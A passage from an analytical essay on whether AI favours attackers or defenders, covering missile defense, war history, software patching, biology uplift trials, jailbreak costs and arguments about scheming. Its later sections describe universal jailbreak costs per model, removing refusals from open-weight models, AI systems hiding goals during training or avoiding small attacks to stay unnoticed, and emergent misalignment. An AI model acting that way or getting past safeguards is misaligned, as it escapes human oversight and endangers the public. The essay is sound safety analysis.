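If P is 0.5, Q is 1 and the defender fires two interceptors per missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. So 20 missiles produce 5 hits and 200 produce 50, and growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

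The paper leaves attacks with pathogens for future work, so its result does not cover the standard example in arguments about AI. For pathogens, the doubtful condition is again that defenders can cover every way in. Vaccines made one at a time might never cover everything an attacker could design, but filtering indoor air works against many airborne pathogens at once.

Even for software, the conclusion that defenders benefit depends on many assumptions. The basic model treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it, and it assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. It also requires defenders to keep up with attackers' investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over an organization that does not, regardless of which side would have it if both spent more. However, attackers and defenders may find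 the same flaws more often when they use automated tools than when humans do the searching, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a less hopeful model, in which defensive investment gives the attacker more to gain. As the defender invests more, each additional unit of offensive AI becomes more effective relative to an additional unit of defensive AI, so a defender's initial advantage can shrink. This comparison is only about the effect of a little more spending on each side, so defenders might still be safer overall than if they had spent nothing.

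A more basic problem is that almost complete coverage may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerabilities, and attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them. As both search harder, the attacker's expected number of zero days peaks at 250 and then falls. If the defender finds 990 of the 1,000, even an attacker who finds them all is left with ten. That would be a large improvement for ordinary crime, but if one zero day were enough for an irreversible attack, ten would still be too many. Defenders would also have to get through the period that favors attackers before reaching the period that favors defenders.

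### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that earlier technological revolutions mostly did not make attacks noticeably more damaging. War deaths per capita varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

Tabarrok also draws evidence from computing and biology. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor come to threaten a large part of the online economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that moved online. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about a million, but biological attacks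 did not noticeably change. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different bears the burden of proof.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the territory it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes its users easier to attack, so it may not change the balance of power much.

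Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths are a poor measure of the balance. When defense has the advantage, wars can last longer and kill more people, as the First World War did. O'Keefe suggests looking instead at territory or at the number of states in a region, which some theorists expect to fall when conquest is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%.

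These are better measures of conquest than deaths, but they have problems too. Large states needed writing, roads and tax collectors as well as weapons, so their growth does not show that weapons came to favor attackers. The number of states has also risen recently. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because colonies became independent.

O'Keefe also sees an upward trend in the worst wars. Tabarrok's graph shows no conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several per century afterwards. A reader responded that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population without much affecting the world total. The trend may therefore reflect more of the world fighting at the same time, rather than wars becoming deadlier for the countries involved. The graph alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

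Some of Tabarrok's readers objected that technology has clearly shifted the balance in particular periods. In a comment on the essay, Ben Stewart listed castles, which favored defenders until cannon made them obsolete; machine guns and barbed wire, which led to trench warfare; and tanks, which later helped attackers. Defenders sometimes recovered. Fearon describes how seventeenth-century engineers designed fortresses that more than made up for the improvements in artillery since the late fifteenth century. Such shifts could cancel out over six centuries and still be decisive for the people who lived through them.

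Encryption has produced a large and lasting shift in favor of defenders. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of exceptional mathematicians to read each other's messages, and often succeeded. By the early 2020s, anyone could download free software whose encryption, as far as outsiders knew, no government could break directly. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, lets two strangers communicate securely without first meeting to share a secret key, and online commerce depends on it.

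This example also shows a weakness in Tabarrok's evidence on computing. Businesses put valuable things online only because they expected to protect most of them. Without better encryption, the internet economy would have been much smaller, but attackers might have taken about the same share of it. The military budget has a similar weakness as evidence, since it measures what defenders spent, not whether they succeeded.

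Tabarrok's explanation for the stability is probably right about most wars, but it does not apply well to the attackers that matter here. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. O'Keefe makes a similar point about AI systems, which could exploit human weaknesses they do not share. An AI system that no longer needed human labor could make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself.

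Speed could also make past experience misleading. Attackers would gain an advantage if attacks sped up while people still had to approve every defensive step, though not if defense sped up equally. A two-day delay that hardly mattered against human hackers could be far too long against AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that makes destruction much cheaper than protection. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reports that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades. Nobody has demonstrated that any of the resulting systems could intercept even one missile or warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego also led the study group behind the American Physical Society's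 *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which explains that a missile defense provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead could kill a million people in a major city.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration proposed in 2025, was meant to stop missiles, aircraft and drones from any adversary. Its leaders now say that it will first focus on strikes against US leaders and attacks by emerging missile states such as North Korea. Even that is ambitious, because the Physical Society's study, which considered attacks of one to ten North Korean missiles, judged that current US systems' capabilities would probably remain low for 15 years.

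Nevertheless, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One reason is deterrence, since a government that attacks a nuclear power must expect destruction in return. Fearon counts nuclear weapons as favoring the defense, because no one can conquer a state with a secure nuclear force without risking devastation. Nuclear weapons have made countries very easy to destroy but very hard to take over. So a technology can satisfy premise 1, that harm is easier than protection, and still make premise 4, that control changes hands, harder to satisfy.

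It is hard to know how much of the peace is due to deterrence. Fearon notes that Europe's major powers also avoided serious war with each other from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914, before nuclear weapons existed, and that such wars had been getting rarer since 1495. Restraint has also mattered. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, argues that states could have built bombs far larger than any in existence, or bombs designed to leave long-lasting radioactive contamination, but had no practical use for them because they intended to go on living on the same planet. Gwern estimates that fewer than ten states ever had to make that choice, which is a small sample for predicting what thousands of people or AI systems would do.

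### Can people deter an attacker who does not mind dying?

Deterrence works by making an attack a worse bet than leaving things as they are. Suppose an attacker values success at V, failure at F and not attacking at S, and has a probability p of succeeding. Attacking is the better bet when

pV + (1 − p)F > S

If success is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, an attacker that values the status quo at 40 will attack only if its chance of success is above 40%. One that values the status quo at 5 will attack at anything above 5%. The threat of retaliation, which has restrained nuclear states, makes failure worse for the attacker, but it does little against someone who already intends to die. Defenders can still discourage such a person by making success unlikely, and they can try to catch the person beforehand.

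A misaligned AI system with a long-term aim might be easier to deter than a suicidal person, because it probably needs to keep running to achieve that aim. But people would have to know which system was responsible for an attack and be able to threaten something it valued. Threatening to destroy one copy would do little to deter a system with thousands of others. A threat to switch off every major data center would be more serious, but carrying it out would hurt people too, so the system might not believe it. And a system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little to lose by attacking.

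An AI system could also try to seize existing nuclear weapons. One reader thought that such weapons made the offense-defense question less important, but O'Keefe replied that people would still need to know when they could protect the weapons' control systems. Protecting those systems is easier than shooting down missiles, because governments can restrict access to them before any launch.

### What survivors can learn

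Everyone who studies this history belongs to a civilization that survived it. As gwern points out, Tabarrok's graph doesn't include a full-scale nuclear war because nobody would be plotting such a graph after one.

Humanity's survival since 1945 is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If the risk had been 1% a year, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026. At 0.01% a year, the chance would have been about 99%. For an outside observer, survival should therefore raise the odds of the lower estimate relative to the higher one by a factor of only 2.2. People on Earth may not be entitled to even that much reassurance, because they could only find themselves in a world where humanity had survived. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, but the dispute makes little practical difference here, since 81 years is too short to rule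 out a substantial risk.

The historical record is much better evidence about disasters that leave witnesses. If people had often used new technology to kill a few percent of the world's population, historians would know. The rarity of such attacks is some evidence against much larger ones, as long as both would have similar causes. That assumption is reasonable for terrorists, who usually have to carry out smaller attacks before larger ones, but less so for an AI system trying to take over, which would have good reason to avoid any small attack that might warn people about the large one.

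## Does AI now help attackers more than defenders?

In computer security, AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them. That probably favors attackers for now, especially against organizations that are slow to install fixes, although defenders may gain more in the long run. In biology, attacking may have been easier than defending long before AI, and experiments have not yet shown that AI enables beginners to do the laboratory work an attack would require.

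### Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files or take over a computer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes how companies usually deal with one. Someone finds the flaw and tells the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor writes a fix, called a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and releases it with a public notice that lists the affected versions and briefly describes the flaw. Every organization that uses the software then has to work out whether the flaw affects it, test the patch on its own systems and install it.

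A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. In 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows about two months before the WannaCry attack used it to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, although its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. In the same year the credit-reporting agency Equifax acted within days on a notice about a software flaw but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before Equifax noticed.

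Suppose attackers need 50 days after the notice to write a working attack, and an organization needs 60 days to install the patch. The organization is then exposed for 10 days. If AI lets attackers write the attack in one day, the exposure grows to 59 days, and the organization would have to install the patch within 11 days to keep its exposure at 10. If AI instead halved both times, the exposure would fall to five days. So attackers gain when AI cuts more days from writing the attack than from installing the patch.

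There is some evidence that AI now helps attackers more than defenders. Murphy and Stone describe a security researcher who used GPT-4, now a very old model, to study the patches for a flaw in a remote-login program and write a working attack on unpatched systems. One of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public notices and the software's change history. Installing the patches takes businesses much longer. According to UK government figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

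AI speeds up the first step most because a computer can search code and check the results by itself. Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that developers can easily generate training data for this kind of work, and that AI systems can practice on their own. An attempt to exploit a flaw also quickly shows whether it worked. Writing a patch takes more care, because everything else the software does still has to work. Installing one may mean shutting down a machine that a hospital or factory is using.

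AI can write patches too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, AI systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, and they found 77% of them. Google has also used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for it to be fixed before release. Neither case involved the slowest step in defense, which is installing patches on old systems that are already running.

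### What each side gains

Lohn lists 44 ways AI might change computer security and concludes that no single answer covers them all. Many of the effects that favor attackers arise because AI lets one group make many more attempts. AI also gives defenders more to protect, because companies use it to produce more software and add AI components, which attackers can manipulate, to their products. If a few AI models write most of the world's code, the same mistake could appear in thousands of products, though Lohn points out that developers could tell the models to vary their methods.

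AI may help defenders most by doing work that people find tedious. One US government guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and many small organizations lack the staff to follow it. AI could also review the open-source code that many products depend on but few people have time to check. Lohn thinks there is more to gain from testing patches faster than from writing them faster, because fear of breaking something is one of the main reasons for delay.

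Once an attack is under way, defenders have an advantage in computing power. They can run large AI models on their own networks, while an attacker's program must either stay small enough to hide or communicate with an outside server, which may give it away. AI also does little to speed up some steps of an attack, such as copying files or encrypting a disk, and defenders can require human approval before anyone deletes important data. As a last resort, they can disconnect a system or stop offering a service.

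Lohn's list does not include the size of any of these effects, so counting the items for each side would not show which side gains more. Murphy and Stone reach a firmer conclusion by considering only organizations with weak security. They argue that such organizations have been safe mainly because there are too few skilled criminals to attack them all. Suppose an attack on a small company costs $5,000 in skilled labor and has a 2% chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $1,000, so a criminal would lose $4,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable on average, even though the company's defenses are no worse.

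AI may also make it harder for police to identify attackers, who often give themselves away by reusing tools or keeping regular working hours. One reply is that criminals will still hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone doubt this, because attackers cannot always predict how much damage they will do. The group that allegedly attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

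A company with good security can still be vulnerable if its suppliers are slow to fix flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a common encryption library, was easy to fix. But many owners of industrial control systems and network equipment had to wait weeks for manufacturers to build the fix into their products, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

Murphy and Stone still expect a significant shift toward defense in the long run, because AI can review code before anyone uses it and so reduce the number of flaws per line. The gain is small for now, since most code in use is old and the AI models of 2025 were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. AI could also keep track of every machine a company owns, which might have revealed the server that Equifax forgot. They also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on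 their networks. But a company may need years to modernize, and after a wave of attacks companies would compete for the same few security experts.

### The figures for 2026

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 security vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, as reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

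The total is strong evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find, but weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Many of the flaws had probably been in the software for years, and recording them is the first step toward fixing them. The share that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4%. If that share really was the same in both years, the number of flaws they exploited at least doubled, from fewer than 700 of the 2025 total, which was under 50,000, to 1,400 of 100,000.

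In a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). So only about 4% of those flaws were marked as fixed.

That is very different from 2025, when Murphy and Stone could say that writing patches was not what held most defenders back. They cited Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, which says vendors met its disclosure deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list. But a gap this large suggests that fixing becomes a bottleneck when AI reports thousands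 of flaws, especially in software that a few volunteers maintain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result, that more searching eventually favors the defender, assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a fraction f of them, the number left for the attacker to use is

A × (N − f × D) / N

where N is the number of flaws in the software, and A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender find. If there are 1,000 flaws and both sides find all of them, the attacker can use none when f is 1, but 960 when f is 4%. In fact, if f is below one half and both sides search equally hard, more searching *always* helps the attacker. The turn in the defender's favor never comes. A backlog that maintainers clear within a few months would be much less serious than this, because f would then be close to 1 in the end.

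Together, the two sets of figures support the claim that AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. Neither set measures how quickly organizations install the fixes. An unfixed flaw also does no harm until an attacker finds it, so the figures do not show how much damage AI-assisted attacks have caused.

Attackers' tools also need less human help than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical points, but said there was no known real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, says that AI systems have since become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in code, largely autonomously.

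Security expert Bruce Schneier expects the same skill to work on any system of rules. Tax codes have loopholes much as software has vulnerabilities, and someone could give an AI system the world's tax laws and ask it to find profitable loopholes. He worries more about AI exploiting a loophole that nobody asked it to look for, because people might never notice. In 2015 Volkswagen was caught using engine software that behaved differently during emissions tests. The cheat had gone undetected for years, even though engineers had written it on purpose. Schneier thinks an AI system could come up with a similar cheat because its instructions did not rule it out.

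Legal loopholes may be even slower to fix than software flaws, since a legislature has to agree on the change. But unlike a computer, a judge or tax official can refuse to accept an absurd result. An AI system could probably use loopholes to gain money and influence, but it is much less clear that it could use them to gain power that people could not take back.

### Why an outbreak can outrun a vaccine

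A computer network that fails can usually be restored from backups, but a population cannot. If the number of infections doubles every d days, an outbreak that starts with N infections reaches

N × 2^(t/d)

after t days, until immunity or changes in behavior slow it down. Starting from 100 infections and doubling every five days, it would reach about 100 million in 100 days. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to get from a published genome to emergency approval, which was extraordinarily fast.

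Scientists designed one of those vaccines within days, but testing it took most of a year, and making and distributing billions of doses took longer. As with software patches, AI is likely to help most with the design, which was already the quickest step. It could also help plan trials and run factories, but people would still need time to show that a vaccine is safe and to get it to everyone.

However, defenders can respond before a vaccine is ready, and early detection lets them start sooner. In the example above, noticing the outbreak 20 days sooner means four fewer doublings, so there would be one-sixteenth as many infections when the response begins. Tracing and isolating cases may be enough to contain an outbreak while it is small.

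Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent outbreaks by screening orders and refusing those for known pathogens. This reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, but a customer whom one company refuses may find another that does not screen.

Cleaning indoor air can slow the spread of an airborne infection before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once cleaner air and other measures prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. But this is expensive because the equipment has to be in many buildings before an attack.

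Better defenses could also make some attackers less cautious. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, a post on the blog The Course Correct, describes a hypothetical country that has biological weapons but does not use them, for fear that an infection would come back across the border. If its neighbor builds impenetrable walls to keep out armies, the walls also help stop the infection from spreading back, so the country can attack with less risk to its own people. Similarly, if only one country had strong protection against disease, releasing a pathogen could become safer for that country. This concern applies more to states than to terrorists, and it mostly disappears if every country has the protection.

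### Can beginners do the laboratory work with AI?

AI models can provide a lot of information about biology, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill. Researchers therefore run trials to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. For safety, the trials use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from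 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In one basic task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups said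 YouTube had helped them most.

AI helped people much more on tasks they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial because ten participants alternated between using AI and not using it, instead of being assigned at random.

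Earlier studies are just as mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them and reports that several trials from 2024 and 2025 found no significant uplift, but some had only eight or ten participants. Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such numbers directly, because answering questions, writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks.

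Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory exists because practical skills are hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another cause. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have completed the planning correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve people succeeded in the laboratory, which is 41% of those 29. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because the success rate among all 56 was only 21%.

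The reanalysis found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial with current models might find more uplift. The 41% may overstate what beginners could do with perfect advice, because the people who ended up with a workable plan may also have been better at everything else. Still, the trial is now much weaker evidence that beginners can't do the practical work.

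*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that attackers' lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because some misuse would need only basic skills. Robots could also do some of the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and programming, and that one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot successfully followed to assemble pieces of DNA. This is a routine procedure and a much smaller achievement than making a pathogen.

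Trials also take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and the reanalysis came out nearly nine months after that. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a new trial about every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens in the real world. Companies run quicker tests before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared how well novices could plan a hypothetical biological project with Reflection's new model and with an existing one, Kimi K3. But the test was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

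Organized groups and states may be more worrying than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that someone working alone with AI's information and advice is still limited by skill, while an organized group can pool its skills and equipment and make better use of the same help. States already have experts, so AI may improve their abilities by a smaller percentage but still add more danger. The laboratory trials tested beginners, so they provide little evidence about organized groups or states. An experienced biologist would notice bad advice that misled the beginners, and might gain more from good advice.

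### Is AI "often offense dominant"?

The strongest claim that AI favors attackers comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. Under the heading "AI Is Often Offense Dominant", they argue that attackers have a large advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Cures take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. Infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades because it has to run without interruption, depends on old software or comes from a company that no longer exists.

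They make an exception for software that is updated often, such as Chrome. So the argument is narrower than its heading, and it depends more on how slowly defenders respond than on what AI does. They conclude that people should widely share technologies that favor defenders, and restrict those that favor attackers and could be catastrophic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much less certain. It says the balance in computer security will depend partly on who gets access to AI models and who pays for research on defense. In biology, it accepts that AI provides useful information but stresses how little anyone knows about the effect on real attacks. Dario Amodei's view of the present balance in biology is closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but he adds, in the passage that The Course Correct quotes, that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense.

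Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: which side has the easier task, and which side AI helps more. Biology could favor attackers even if AI made no difference. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a good case on the first question but offers few measurements relevant to the second. Trials since then have mostly measured how much AI helps attackers. No comparable trial has measured how much faster AI lets people detect or contain an outbreak.

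For software that updates itself, attackers may benefit while maintainers work through the backlog of newly found flaws. Defenders should then gain the advantage, because a vendor can check new code with the same AI that attackers would use and send a fix to every user within days. This depends on the vendor having models at least as good as the attackers' and enough people to act on the flaws those models find.

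Over the next few years, AI is very likely to help those who attack old infrastructure and small organizations more than those who defend them, because the owners are slow to install fixes and criminals can now afford to attack them. In the long run, AI could help either side more. It will make replacing old systems cheaper, but a water company, for example, will still have to pay for the replacement and keep the water running during the change. Most of these attacks would be costly and some could kill people, but societies have so far recovered from all such attacks.

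In biology, the short-run danger comes mainly from people who already have some skill, and nobody has measured well how much AI helps them. Beginners seem to get modest help in the laboratory from 2025 models and could get more from newer ones. The long-run balance between attackers and defenders depends less on AI than on whether governments pay for detection, screening and clean air before an attack. If they do, pathogens could become much harder to spread, even those designed by AI to evade existing vaccines.

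## Is a safe AI system harder to build than a dangerous one?

Attackers can use AI only if they find a model that will help them. Developers try to stop such misuse with safeguards and rely on alignment to keep a model from causing harm that nobody asked for. Both make an AI system more work to build. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a new model that the company released in two versions in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for access.

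A safe AI system is harder to build than a dangerous one in a trivial sense, since it takes all the same work plus the work of making it safe. That extra work seems manageable when a company runs the model on its own computers, but safeguards are much easier to remove from models that anyone can download. It is less certain that the work of alignment is manageable, because newer models behave better in tests but the tests are becoming harder to trust.

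### How safeguards against misuse work

The most common safeguard is trained refusal. After a model has learned from a huge collection of text, its developer trains it further to turn down harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place, so someone who gets past the refusal can obtain that knowledge.

Filters are separate programs that check users' requests, the model's answers or its written reasoning, and block what they classify as dangerous. They miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. If users send a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, the filter stops 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. Companies can block fewer harmless requests by filtering only a few subjects. According to the *Frontier AI Trends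 Report*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute reviews two years of its tests, subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this with text about biological threats. Their models were no worse at other subjects, and they resisted relearning the removed knowledge during further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. A sufficiently capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

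Removing data is most useful for open-weight models, because trained refusals and filters do little to protect them. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. UK AISI says basic techniques can remove refusals cheaply.

### What it costs to defeat them

Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to defeat them. They call a successful attack a jailbreak, and one that works on a wide range of harmful requests a universal jailbreak.

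UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the attacks have become harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to make the older one answer questions about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

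There has been much less progress in other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests of this kind, describes a model whose biological safeguards took about five hours to defeat, while those in other areas took about 10 minutes. More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

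By July 2026, some companies' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four leading models. It estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested and $24 for one that worked only in cybersecurity. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

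These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. But an attacker who gets a model to answer still has more to do, as the laboratory trials with beginners showed.

An attacker who can choose among the four models will pay $58, not $14,000. That would stay true even if the two best-defended companies raised their figure to $1 million, provided Grok was capable enough for the job. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem again. Encouragingly, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defense and that other companies already use the defenses that would close the gap, so the companies with weak safeguards could have strong ones without new science.

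Even strong safeguards will not prevent all misuse. Building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time, so someone will probably release one without safeguards eventually. UK AISI thinks safeguards can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Citing outside data, it put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated a gap of about three months in December 2026, which is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself but not to put air filters in every school.

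### Do harmful goals outnumber good ones?

The counting argument is one reason to expect misaligned AI even without a hostile user. An AI system could end up with any of an enormous number of goals, and only a few would be good for people, so training will probably produce one of the others. A more specific version is about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only to protect a hidden goal. In this version, schemers greatly outnumber systems that behave well because their goals are good, since almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to scheme.

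Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, cannot learn anything useful. For example, a network that has learned to sort images into ten categories could label 1,000 new images in 10^1,000 different ways, only one of which is entirely right. Someone who treated all of these as equally likely would expect the network to do no better than guessing. But trained networks often label most new images correctly, because training makes some labelings more likely than others.

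Suppose harmful goals outnumber good ones by a million to one, and training makes each good goal k times as likely as each harmful one. The chance of getting a good goal is then

k / (k + 1,000,000)

That is one in a million if k is 1, 50% if k is a million, and 99.9% if k is a billion. We learn very little from counting the goals until we know k.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. Far more of these settings may produce general patterns than memorized nonsense. Counting them could therefore have predicted that networks would learn, and the count might still favor scheming. This correction is reasonable, but nobody knows how to do such a count for goals.

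The more serious problem is that k might be close to 1 for the goals that developers most need to tell apart. Training rewards a system for what it does, so a system that wants to help people and one that only pretends to will earn the same reward as long as both behave well. If training favors the honest system, it must be for some other reason, such as honesty being simpler.

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope argued that training would tend to remove any capacity a network devoted to secret plotting, because the network could use that capacity to do its task better. This is plausible if plotting takes a lot of computation, but less so if it takes very little or if the same planning skills also help the system with its task.

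They also point out that developers can inspect and change every number in a network and rerun an experiment as often as they like, which no parent or employer can do with a person. These are large advantages with present models, but they might not be enough with a system that understood its own training better than its developers did, since it could behave differently outside experiments.

### Can bad training in one area spread to others?

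Experiments are better evidence than counting about what training produces. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set they had chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

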